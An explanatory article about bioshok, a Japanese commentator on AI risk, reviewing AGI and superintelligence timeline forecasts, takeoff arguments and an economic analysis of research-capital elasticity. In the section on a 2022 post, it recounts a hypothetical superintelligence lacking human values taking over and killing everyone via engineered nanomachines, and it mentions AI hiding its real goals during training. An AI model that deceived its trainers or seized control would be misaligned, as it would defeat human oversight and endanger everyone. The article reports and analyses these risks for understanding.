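# bioshok's forecasts of AGI and superintelligence

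## Who bioshok is, and the first forecasts of 2022 and 2023

bioshok is the pseudonym of a commentator who writes in Japanese about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) and about the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They post mainly on the social network X, as @bioshok3. They also have an account on LessWrong, an English-language forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and there bioshok offers a one-line introduction: someone who regularly tweets in Japanese about alignment and AGI risk. The copy of that profile on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, links to the X account of bioshok3, which ties the two accounts together. The few comments under it are mostly questions, on the history of the term "AI alignment", on AI systems that might hide their real goals during training, and on how fast technology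 could advance once superintelligence exists.

bioshok also has a blog on the Japanese platform Hatena. *技術未来予想* ("Predictions of future technology"), a page on the note-sharing site Scrapbox where someone is working out their own predictions, lists the blog as something to read. The page also links to a YouTube talk in which bioshok goes through a manifesto on the coexistence of intelligences.

bioshok's longest work by far is *AIのもたらす深刻なリスクとその歴史的背景* ("The serious risks AI brings and their historical background"), dated 30 January 2024 and about 150 pages long (bioshok3, 2024). It explains why researchers and politicians had begun to treat AI as a possible threat to human survival, where that worry came from, and which technical and political remedies people had proposed. bioshok said they wrote it because hardly anything in Japanese covered the whole subject. Their work largely explains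 a debate held mostly in English to Japanese readers, so most of the forecast dates in their writing come from other people.

### The terms

In the 2024 text, AGI means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, so that it could replace a scientist, a chief executive or a novelist. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural revolution. A system could be TAI without being AGI, since it might transform the economy while still failing at some things people do easily, but bioshok gives one rough description for both and usually writes "AGI/TAI". For superintelligence, bioshok uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition: an intellect far smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general knowledge and social skill.

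None of these terms has an agreed test. The researcher Andy Matuschak argues that speculation about AGI dates means little without a fixed definition. He says GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was already a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" by one reasonable definition, because it usually did at least as well as a well-educated teenager on short intellectual tasks. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore give dates decades apart because they define AGI differently.

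A timeline is an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. Ideally it gives a probability for each year, but forecasters usually quote only the median, the year by which they think the chance reaches 50%. The median alone doesn't show how likely they think it is that this AI will arrive much earlier, much later or never. For example, the blog post *My AI Opinions*, which defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, puts the chance at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Its median is 2034, but it gives a one-in-four chance that AGI arrives at least seven years earlier.

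That early part of the distribution matters most to bioshok. They explain that people estimate when AGI will arrive because the date affects how urgently they should deal with the danger, and that a danger this large can be urgent even at a probability well below 50%.

### The early X post

The earliest forecast connected with bioshok comes second-hand from *AGI*, another Scrapbox page, which paraphrases one of bioshok's X posts in English without giving its date. According to the paraphrase, even the Nikkei, Japan's main business newspaper, was starting to predict a futuristic scenario for around 2030; AI would reach the computing capacity of a human by 2026; and forecasters on Metaculus, an online platform that pools predictions from many people, expected "weak general systems" around 2028. The paraphrase then lists robotics systems that take instructions in ordinary language or learn from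 human actions, and concludes that this future "seems highly likely".

Judging by the contents, the most likely date is late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release on 30 November and some months before GPT-4. Of the six robotics systems on the list, Google's SayCan appeared in April 2022 and the latest, VIMA and InstructRL, in October 2022. The Metaculus figure also fits, because the platform's median for weak AGI was 2028 on 31 October 2022. The median had fallen to a little over two years away by the time *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

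The 2028 figure comes from Metaculus and the 2030 scenario from the Nikkei. The 2026 figure is unattributed in the paraphrase and could be the newspaper's, bioshok's or a third party's. The source of the closing verdict is also a little uncertain, because the Scrapbox writer does not mark where bioshok's post ends and their own comment begins. If the verdict is bioshok's, then bioshok endorsed the general picture without giving a probability for any of the years.

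### Computing power and the brain

The claim about 2026 compares machines with the brain, and there are at least three ways to do that.

One approach is to compare how many operations the brain and a chip perform each second. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals, and each passes a signal about once a second on average. If one signal counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second. Nvidia's H100 chip, new in late 2022, performs about 10^15 at the precision AI models commonly use. By this count, a single chip already matched the brain when bioshok was writing. If each synapse does the work of a hundred or a thousand operations, which some researchers think possible, matching the brain would take a rack or a room full of chips.

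Another way is to compare the computation used to train a model with the computation a brain performs while growing up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so the same assumptions give 10^23 to 10^24 operations. Google had already passed this threshold too, using about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train PaLM, its large language model of April 2022.

The third comparison is between the number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted during training) and the number of synapses. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, nearly 200 times fewer than the lower figure for synapses, 10^14. But the largest language models had grown more than a thousandfold between 2018 and 2022, and at that rate they would have reached 10^14 parameters by about 2026. The year may come from this trend, though the paraphrase doesn't confirm it.

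Parity would mainly show that one obstacle to AGI is gone. If computers were a million times weaker than the brain, AGI would need software a million times more efficient than the brain's, and scepticism about early dates would be easy to defend. With comparable hardware, that argument fails. But a chip as fast as a brain does nothing brain-like until somebody finds the right program or a way to train one, and hardware parity can't be used to estimate how long that will take. The lifetime count also makes machines look closer to the brain than they are, because it leaves out all the computation involved in the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the structure of a newborn's brain.

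Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a forecasting model in 2020 on several comparisons of this kind, ranging from the computation of a single lifetime to that of all evolution. In her model, there was only about an 8% chance that the computing power needed for transformative AI would be within reach by 2030. So one can accept brain parity in 2026 and still think AGI by 2030 is unlikely.

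### What Metaculus asked

The 2028 figure is easy to misread as a date for AGI. Metaculus runs two separate questions, and bioshok was relaying the one with the lower bar. To count as weakly general, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person by conversation, at the standard of the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot competition
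- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics sections of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours' worth of play

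The main AGI question replaces these with harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio as well as text, against judges who are trying to expose it. It must assemble a complicated model car from instructions, given a suitable robot body. It must also average 90% on a broad exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. The Decoder, a news site about AI, explained that both questions require one unified system that can explain what it is doing, so a combination of four specialist programs would not qualify. For both questions, the date that counts is when the public learns of the system, which may be some time after a laboratory has built it.

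A system could pass all four of the weak tests and still be useless as a scientist or a chief executive, so weak AGI falls well short of AGI as bioshok defines it. On the same day in October 2022, the forecasters bioshok cited had a median of 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for the main question. Quoting the early post as a prediction of AGI in 2028 therefore puts AGI twelve years earlier than those forecasters did.

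### The robots

The post comes closest to an argument with its six robotics systems, four of which take instructions in language. In SayCan, a language model proposes next steps for a request such as cleaning up a spilled drink, a second model estimates which of them the robot can carry out from where it is, and the robot takes the step with the best combined score. PerAct learns from a few demonstrations to turn a sentence and a three-dimensional image of the scene into a robot arm's next movement. VIMA accepts prompts that mix words and pictures, and InstructRL uses a model already trained on images and text to help a robot follow instructions. The other two, WHIRL and VIP, learn from videos of people doing things.

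Together they gave some reason to expect generality. What models had learned from text and images made for other purposes helped robots move objects, so engineers no longer had to program each task from scratch. But these were research demonstrations on limited sets of tasks in laboratories, simulators and a few kitchens, and nobody knew how far they were from a robot that could cope with any household. Progress in robotics also bears more on the 2040 date than on the 2028 one, because the main question involves a robot, unlike the weak AGI question.

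The post's lines of evidence are also not independent of each other. Metaculus forecasters read the same papers and watched the same trends in computing power, and their median already reflected both. Someone who takes the median and moves it earlier because of SayCan is counting SayCan twice.

### From ChatGPT to the end of 2023

Another post from about the same time survives in bioshok's original Japanese on the Scrapbox page *汎用人工知能* ("Artificial general intelligence"). It responds to a document in which eight researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave their opinions on a list of arguments that AGI would be ruinous for humanity. bioshok says the researchers responded in August "of this year", which dates the post to 2022. bioshok was struck that nearly all eight agreed that a superintelligence without human values could easily take over. To illustrate the argument, bioshok describes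 an AI that gets people to manufacture a DNA sequence, uses the result to seed time-delayed nanomachines, and kills everyone within seconds. bioshok found it far too alarming ("ヤバすぎる") that DeepMind's own staff largely agreed. The post gives no date for AGI, but it shows why dates mattered to bioshok, who already took the danger seriously and saw how long people had to prepare as the open question.

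GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and forecasts quickly moved earlier. The Metaculus median for the main AGI question moved to October 2031, from mid-2057 a year earlier, The Decoder reported. bioshok's posts from these months survive mainly as references. In the 2024 text, bioshok cites three of their own posts, from 27 March, 10 October and 27 October 2023. These dates are certain because X builds the time of posting into each post's number. bioshok uses the posts as sources for the timelines of, respectively, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning; Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. All three men expected AGI, or thought it possible, within a couple of decades at most.

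In 2023, as in late 2022, bioshok collected and shared other people's forecasts. They don't name a year by which they give AGI a 50% chance in the two Scrapbox posts, the 2024 text's discussion of when AGI might arrive, or the LessWrong comments. The shift from 2028 for weak AGI to 2031 for full AGI comes from Metaculus forecasts on two different questions, so it doesn't show a change in bioshok's own view.

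## The January 2024 case that AGI may come early

In the long text of January 2024, bioshok writes that some researchers and policymakers had begun to treat advanced AI as an urgent problem because AI was improving faster than most people had expected and very few people were working on how to keep it under control. By bioshok's figures, about 400 of the world's roughly 100,000 AI researchers worked on alignment. The forecasts of AGI and TAI support the first of these reasons.

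### The surprise of 2022

bioshok's account of fast progress begins with scaling laws, the rule of thumb that a model's loss falls as its developers increase its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its data, which for a language model means the next word of a text. Researchers had known the pattern since about 2017, according to bioshok. It lets a developer estimate the loss of a larger model before building it. But it doesn't reveal what that model will be able to do, because a skill such as arithmetic can stay near zero while the loss falls steadily, and then improve quickly.

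bioshok writes that the abilities of large language models suddenly began to grow in early 2022, when people found better ways to prompt them. The text links to work on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples and the model writes out its intermediate steps before answering. This let large models solve problems they had failed before, with no extra training. bioshok also names the language model PaLM, the image generator DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's general-purpose agent Gato as the start of a period in which AI exceeded most people's expectations.

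As evidence of the surprise, bioshok cites *Do recent breakthroughs mean transformative AI is coming sooner than we thought?* (2022) by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization in the effective altruism movement. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on three AI benchmarks over five years. Steinhardt at first thought the forecasts were aggressive, but a year later the actual scores were ahead of the forecasts on all three. The best model's score on a set of hard high-school mathematics problems rose from 7% to 50% that year, more progress than the forecasters had expected in five. A PhD student at Berkeley scored about 75% on the same problems.

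bioshok argues that AI progress surprised machine-learning researchers and forecasters as well as the public. bioshok therefore considers it only partly right to say, as people often do, that AI had been advancing impressively for years and the public merely noticed when ChatGPT gave it a convenient interface. The timing of changes in Metaculus forecasts supports bioshok's view. 80,000 Hours reported that the median forecast for AGI had already fallen from 2055 to 2040 by August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. That was nearly two-thirds of the total drop, which later brought the median to 2031.

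### Six forecasts and their originals

bioshok lists six forecasts to show how far expectations had moved:

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier forecast | Forecast in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AGI | 2050s (in about 2021) | 2031 |
| AI researchers in a survey | Machines better than people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Ajeya Cotra | TAI | About 2050 | 2040 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AGI | In 20–50 years | In 5–20 years |
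| Sam Altman | AGI or superintelligence | None given | By 2031 |
| Shane Legg | AGI | None given | 50% by 2028 |

The Metaculus figures are correct, but the platform's earlier forecasts fluctuated more than they suggest. In a comment under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), Greg Colbourn noted that the median on what seems to be the weak AGI question rose from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021. Anyone following the trend at that point would have concluded that AGI was getting further away. By the spring of 2023, the same median was January 2026. Forecasters whose median moves 15 years later and then about 20 years earlier, all within three years, don't have a firm basis for any particular date.

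In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues how fast they expected AI to progress. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of reaching it by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. bioshok treats high-level machine intelligence as roughly equivalent to AGI, though it is a higher bar than doing nearly all cognitive work.

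Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The forecast was 50% by 2116, and 10% only by 2037, although this seems almost the same event as high-level machine intelligence. The question format also affected the forecasts. Respondents who named a year for each probability put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Even 34 years was less than the previous survey's combined forecast of 37 years, so wording alone doesn't explain the 13-year shift. But forecasts for 32 specific tasks repeated from the 2022 survey moved earlier by only one year on average.

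bioshok gives only the 2047 date, as most reports did. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, later combined the two questions and got a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048. Part of the difference comes from a new way of averaging the respondents, which Adamczewski had very little confidence was an improvement. The reanalysis is more useful for showing how much the researchers disagreed: the middle half of them put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

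Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, but new evidence explains only part of the change. She had also lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she imagined AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of machine-learning research, because such AI would soon help build systems that could do the rest. She put this first in a list of reasons ordered roughly by importance. Another reason was that her 2020 model had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar could buy.

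Hinton's forecast probably comes from a CBS News interview in March 2023. The University of Toronto quoted him as saying that he used to think general-purpose AI might be "20 to 50 years" away and now thought it might be "20 years or less". The quotation has no lower limit of five years. Analytics India Magazine later gave his new range as 5–20 years, but it gave his old one as 30–50.

The forecasts from Altman and Legg have the weakest support, since their only source is bioshok's X posts. bioshok says that Altman "suggested" AGI or something beyond it by 2031, but gives no probability. The text has no earlier figure for either man, so their forecasts can't show that anyone's expectations changed.

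### Epoch's two averages

Forecasts chosen because they moved earlier are a poor guide to what forecasters believed overall. bioshok also uses a broader collection, a January 2023 review by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in machine learning. Epoch sorted ten forecasts into two kinds. In a model-based forecast, someone uses explicit assumptions and estimated inputs to calculate when TAI or AGI will arrive. A judgement-based forecast is what a person or group believes after weighing everything they know, which may include the models.

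Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, which is based on comparisons with the brain and evolution, received half the weight among the models. Her estimates of the training computation needed ranged from 10^24 to 10^52 operations, and she projected when somebody could afford that much as algorithms improved, hardware got cheaper and budgets grew.

Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" don't depend on how today's AI works. Davidson treated AI research as a series of attempts that had all failed so far, and asked how likely the next ones were to succeed. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success after *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year from 1956, when the field began, to 2022 counts as one failed attempt, *n* is 67 and the chance for 2023 is 1/69, about 1.4%. But the same rule would have given AI a 50% chance of success in its first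 year, so Davidson used versions with a lower starting probability. He also tried other definitions of an attempt, such as a year of one researcher's work.

The remaining models extrapolate from the rate of past discoveries, from the technology needed to simulate a whole brain, and from how often the world economy has moved to a much faster mode of growth.

The judgements came from Samotsvety (a team of forecasters with strong track records), Metaculus, Cotra's 2022 update, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and the 2022 edition of the researcher survey.

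| Forecast | Epoch's weight | Chance by 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | After 2100 |
| Economic growth modes | 0.16 | 3% | After 2100 |
| Past discoveries | 0.03 | 4% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain simulation | 0.03 | 1% | 2064 |
| **Model-based average** | | **8%** | **2089** |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 2043 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 0.23 | 29% | 2039 |
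| Cotra, 2022 | 0.17 | 15% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 2060 |
| Researcher survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 12% | 2059 |
| **Judgement-based average** | | **25%** | **2045** |

Eight Epoch employees rated how much they trusted each forecast, and the weights are the averages of their ratings. For the models, they multiplied each probability by its weight and added the results, treating the weight as the chance that the model's assumptions are right. For the judgements, they took the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't).

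The 44-year gap between the two medians comes mostly from the models based only on broad historical patterns. These have nearly half the weight on the model side, and their medians all fall after 2100. Small choices also affect the early figures. Multiplying the 2030 probabilities in the table by their weights gives about 6%, but the published figure is 8% because Epoch's staff fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before averaging. Karnofsky's 24% by 2030 comes from such a curve. He had written only that the chance by 2036 was above 10%. Epoch AI warned readers to take the averages with "a large pinch of salt", partly because the forecasts don't all use the same definition of AGI or TAI.

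The review was also a year old when bioshok used it, and forecasters had since come to expect AGI much sooner. It gives Metaculus's forecast as 2039, while bioshok's own list, a few pages earlier, gives 2031. With up-to-date figures, the judgement-based average would probably have been higher than 25%. According to the later blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's biological anchors report was right about much of what drove AI progress, but a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

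### From an early chance to urgency

bioshok doesn't choose between 2045 and 2089. They look instead at the chances of 8% and 25% by 2030, call them large, and conclude that nobody can currently ignore the catastrophic risks from such AI and the superintelligence that might follow. Elsewhere in the text they say that AI able to do serious harm may arrive in the coming decades, and within ten years at the earliest. They present that as a view that had gained ground internationally, so it isn't quite a forecast of their own.

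This argument doesn't depend on a median forecast. Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive after 2080 can still accept it if they also see a substantial chance of AGI in the next few years. 80,000 Hours made the same kind of argument in 2022, saying it was hard to rule out, "say, a 10% chance" of TAI within ten years. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) shared Cotra's update, and a commenter suggested adding her 15% chance of TAI by 2030 to the title to "avoid the impression they think we're ok until 2040".

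Whether a chance is large enough to matter depends on the harm. bioshok reports that the typical researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction at 5–10%, depending on the question. bioshok doesn't multiply this by 8–25%, but doing so gives between 0.4% and 2.5%. This is only a rough guide, since the survey didn't ask specifically about AI that arrives by 2030. But even the low end is a 1 in 250 chance of human extinction, which few people would accept from any other technology. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is negligible, as Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun did, can reject the conclusion without disputing any of the dates.

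The dates rest on less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Cotra appears on both sides of Epoch's table, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models. 80,000 Hours thought Metaculus had partly just caught up with people who already worked on AI safety. Cotra said that most of her social circle believed in short timelines, and that for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short. If these people share a mistake, averaging their forecasts won't remove it. Davidson's method is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't use recent AI breakthroughs, and it still gives a 6% chance by 2030. The 6% supports bioshok's argument better than the 25% does, because it doesn't depend on the excitement of 2022.

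Altman and Legg also had reasons to favour early dates, as AI laboratories attract money and staff partly through the promise of AGI. But not everyone with this incentive predicts early AGI. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said "I don't think we're close to that" in the CBS report that carried Hinton's new estimate (News On 6, *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI*). Epoch's averages include neither Altman nor Legg, so bioshok's argument holds without them.

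The differences in definition are a bigger problem. Samotsvety's forecast was for an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test, Metaculus's for one that could also assemble a model car, and Cotra's for one that could speed up AI research. An average of the three isn't the probability of any one event, and none of them is what bioshok worries about, AI capable of catastrophic harm. An AI that automates AI research might be dangerous years before it can build the car, and one that passes the Turing test might be fairly harmless.

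bioshok has a second argument for anyone who finds all these dates too early. Technical and political problems can take decades to solve, so it is reasonable to start now even if advanced AI is decades away and catastrophe isn't especially likely. Societies usually introduce a technology first and fix its problems later; by bioshok's count, the modern seat belt came 43 years after the Model T Ford. With advanced AI, an early failure of control could take away people's ability to fix anything afterwards.

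This makes the case for preparing depend much less on the 2030 date, but the two arguments favour different kinds of preparation. If solutions take decades, research that began in 2024 would come too late for AGI in 2030. The 8–25% chance therefore mainly supports measures that could work within a few years, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, securing them against theft and regulating their developers. The slower research helps mostly if AGI arrives later.

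## How soon superintelligence would follow, from 2024 to 2026

In the January 2024 text, bioshok argues that superintelligence may follow AGI by only a few years. The length of this gap also affects how much time people have to prepare. If it lasted decades, researchers could study AGI and put it to work while they figured out how to control superintelligence.

### Takeoff in the 2024 text

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. bioshok expects many readers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and answers them with an argument from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Nobody can double a brain's memory or make it run faster, but the owner of a human-level program could add hardware to increase its memory or speed by several orders of magnitude. The owner could also feed it more data, such as the contents of the internet, and neither step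 would require a better algorithm. The AI might also improve itself without human help, each version building a better one, until its abilities grew explosively. Bostrom thought takeoff might take years rather than decades, and in the most extreme case minutes.

The point about hardware and data is somewhat weaker now than when Bostrom's book came out in 2014. Developers already train language models on much of the internet's text and on some of the world's largest computers, so an AGI built this way would have less of either left to gain quickly. But the chips that train a model can also run a huge number of copies of it, and bioshok's main example relies on this.

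bioshok writes that on 31 December 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow AGI within about 10 months. But the question bioshok links to covers the interval from *weak* AGI to "oracle ASI", a superintelligence that answers questions. Counting 10 months from the spring 2023 median for weak AGI, January 2026, would put superintelligence in late 2026, about five years before the median for AGI itself. This isn't quite a contradiction, because the AGI question requires a system that can assemble a model car, which an oracle needn't be able to do. More likely, different people answered the different questions and didn't check that their forecasts were consistent. It would therefore be a mistake to add the 10 months to the AGI median of 2031 and expect superintelligence in about 2032, and bioshok doesn't do this.

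bioshok also mentions a report that models takeoff using estimates of the brain's computation. By their summary, progress speeds up considerably once AI can automate about 20% of cognitive tasks, so much of the acceleration would come before AGI. They add that these arguments assume continuous improvement, and that nobody can rule out a sudden jump.

### Many fast copies

bioshok doesn't think superintelligence requires AI to become better at thinking than people are. Their example is "GPT-2030", Jacob Steinhardt's estimate of what a large language model might be like in 2030. It has two versions:

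- **Normal speed.** Each copy works 5 times as fast as a person, so it does a year's work in 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 months. With 1.8 million copies, the developer gets 1.8 million years of work in that time.
- **High speed.** The developer pays 5 times as much per operation to make each copy 25 times faster. A copy now works 5 × 25 = 125 times as fast as a person and does a year's work in 365 ÷ 125 = 2.9 days. It also performs 25 times as many operations a second at 5 times the price, so it costs 125 times as much to run. The same budget pays for 1.8 million ÷ 125 = 14,400 copies, which do about 14,000 years of work in three days.

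At high speed, the same money buys only a fifth as much work. High speed makes sense when each step depends on the last, as in a long proof, so more workers wouldn't help.

bioshok notes that the United States has only about 3,000 mathematicians, and infers that GPT-2030 could do a year's work for every mathematician in the world every few days. The 3,000 is probably a count of people with that job title, which would leave out most professors. A larger number doesn't change the picture much, though. If the world has 100,000 research mathematicians, the fast copies would need about three weeks to match a year of their work. This does assume that each copy is as good as a professional.

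Bostrom has names for both versions. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organization, such as a company or a state. bioshok concludes that there is good reason to expect the collective kind even without an explosion in the quality of AI's thinking. Anyone who thinks AGI may come early should therefore take early superintelligence seriously too. Early superintelligence must be less likely than early AGI, since it also requires a short takeoff, and bioshok doesn't put a probability on it.

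Mathematics also suits the example best, because a mathematician needs little besides time to think, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. To a copy that thinks 125 times as fast as a person, a one-week experiment would feel like nearly two and a half years.

### From superintelligence to new technology

bioshok took up a similar problem in two comments on LessWrong, written between April 2025 and 23 April 2026. Both concern *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months.

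In a comment to an *AI 2027* author, bioshok accepts that an intelligence explosion is possible and says they aren't sceptical of a technology explosion, in which superintelligence compresses centuries of technological progress into a few years. They ask how much of an industrial explosion this would require. *The Industrial Explosion*, by rosehadshar and Davidson, describes an industrial explosion as robot factories building more and better robot factories. As bioshok reads *AI 2027*, its AIs make several centuries of progress in one or two years without a very large expansion of industry.

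Neither comment gives a date for AGI or superintelligence. bioshok assumes superintelligence and asks how fast things would move afterwards, so the comments don't show that bioshok's timeline had changed since 2024.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander discusses a related objection, that takeoff would last decades because a shortage of computing power would slow the improvement of AI, while regulation and the time it takes to build factories would slow its effect on the economy. On computing power, *AI 2027* argues that better researchers get more out of the same chips. About half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so ten times as much algorithmic progress would mean about five times as much progress overall, even with no new chips. This is a reasonable answer for AI research, which is done in data centres, but it doesn't help with research that needs microscopes,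 test reactors or patients.

### Why the elasticity matters

bioshok's other comment is about a footnote by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organization Forethought. Its main claim is more modest than the scenario's: Forethought expects a century of technological progress in a decade. According to bioshok, the footnote assumes that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research capital is 1. Labour here means thinking, by people or AI, and capital means equipment such as laboratories and instruments.

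The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs only work in a fixed proportion, like drivers and buses. At 1, every doubling of labour raises output by the same percentage, however little equipment each researcher has. If labour has a weight of 0.7, that percentage is 62%. Below 1, each doubling of labour raises output by a smaller percentage than the last, and output approaches a ceiling set by the equipment.

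The standard formula for an elasticity *σ* other than 1 is

output = (0.7 × *L*^*r* + 0.3 × *K*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

*L* is labour, *K* is capital, and output is the rate at which research produces new ideas, all as multiples of today's levels.

An example, which isn't bioshok's, shows how much the elasticity matters. Suppose AI supplies 1,000 times as much research labour while the equipment stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, output rises to 1,000^0.7, or about 126, times today's. With an elasticity of 0.75, *r* is −1/3, and 1,000^(−1/3) is 0.1. The bracket is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37, so output is 0.37^(−3), or about 20, times today's. Even with unlimited labour, the bracket can't fall below 0.3, so output can't exceed 0.3^(−3), or about 37, times today's.

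| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with 10 billion times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 10 million | None |
| 0.8 | 31 | 120 | 123 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 37 | 37 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

bioshok takes the lower values from Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*. These economists measured the stock of research capital in the United States, used patent applications as the measure of research output, and estimated an elasticity of 0.7–0.8 for 1968–2019. Other economists had argued that ideas are getting harder to find. Growiec and colleagues concluded that the capital needed to find them has become scarce.

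With 10 billion times as much cognitive work, bioshok calculates how much research capital would have to grow:

| Elasticity | For 100 years of progress | For 300 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not given | About 3 times |
| 0.75 | About 17 times | Several hundred thousand times |
| 0.7 | About 45 times | About 650,000 times |

By bioshok's estimate, the capital for 300 years at an elasticity of 0.75 would be worth hundreds of times the current world economy.

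If each further advance takes more research than the last, a century of progress requires far more than 100 years of research at today's rate. That would explain why these requirements are so high. If advances didn't get harder, 37 times today's research output would produce a century of progress in under three years. bioshok doesn't explain how they convert between research output and years of progress, but their figures roughly fit the formula above if 100 years of progress takes about 700 times today's research output and 300 years takes about 10 million times.

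### What the figures mean for the pace

An elasticity of 0.75 doesn't rule out Forethought's scenario of a century of progress in a decade. To grow 17-fold in ten years, research capital would have to grow by about a third each year, which is far faster than any large economy grows but not obviously impossible for one sector that robots are helping to build. To grow that much in two years, it would have to quadruple each year. So bioshok is being generous to *AI 2027* in suggesting that its scenario might still produce about 100 years of progress in one or two years at an elasticity of 0.75.

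Quadrupling every year means doubling every six months. In the discussion under *The Industrial Explosion*, one commenter doubted that factories could copy themselves that fast. Solar panels take one to four years to produce the energy used to make them, and wind turbines about half a year, so a factory that runs on either can't double any faster. Another replied that this is a limit of present technology, since duckweed, a small water plant, also runs on sunlight and doubles within days. One of the post's authors noted that people reinvest only about 20% of what the economy produces, while the post assumes 100%. If they kept consuming the rest, each doubling would take five times as long. One commenter thought that even with full reinvestment, the post's pace was perhaps two to four times slower than the scenario's.

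bioshok asks whether superintelligence could raise the elasticity towards 1, by getting more information from the same apparatus or by replacing experiments with simulations. It may not have to. One of the post's authors guessed that superintelligence might learn ten times as much as people do from each experiment. In the formula, that has the same effect as ten times as much equipment, even if the elasticity stays at 0.75. The 17-fold expansion for a century of progress then shrinks to 1.7-fold, which is quite plausible within two years. The expansion for 300 years would still be in the tens of thousands.

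Nobody knows whether ten is the right number. A commenter argued for a much higher one, because modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge at the first attempt, while ancient builders may have needed a thousand failures. The author agreed that the advantage could conceivably reach 10,000. The historical data that Growiec and colleagues used are less encouraging. The productivity of research labour rose by about 1% a year, but the productivity of research capital only went up and down in cycles.

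That data also doesn't show what would happen after superintelligence. American research labour grew by only a modest factor between 1968 and 2019, but bioshok applies the estimate to a 10-billion-fold increase. With that much more labour, scientists would probably reorganize their work around abundant thinking, as they already do when they replace wind tunnels with simulations, and the elasticity might change. Patent applications are also a crude measure of progress. Even the estimated range of 0.7–0.8 leaves the result uncertain, since with today's equipment an elasticity of 0.7 limits output to 17 times today's level and 0.8 limits it to 123 times.

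bioshok calls the elasticity decisive, but the amount of cognitive work matters just as much if the elasticity is 1. Forethought estimates that AI could overtake all human researchers and then grow a further millionfold within a decade, even if its progress slows to half the current rate. With a millionfold increase in place of bioshok's 10 billion, 300 years of progress would need about 6 billion times as much capital, instead of 3 times. A century would still need no extra equipment at all. The case for several centuries in a year or two is therefore weak even on the assumption that favours it, unless AI labour grows far beyond a millionfold or gets much more out of each experiment.

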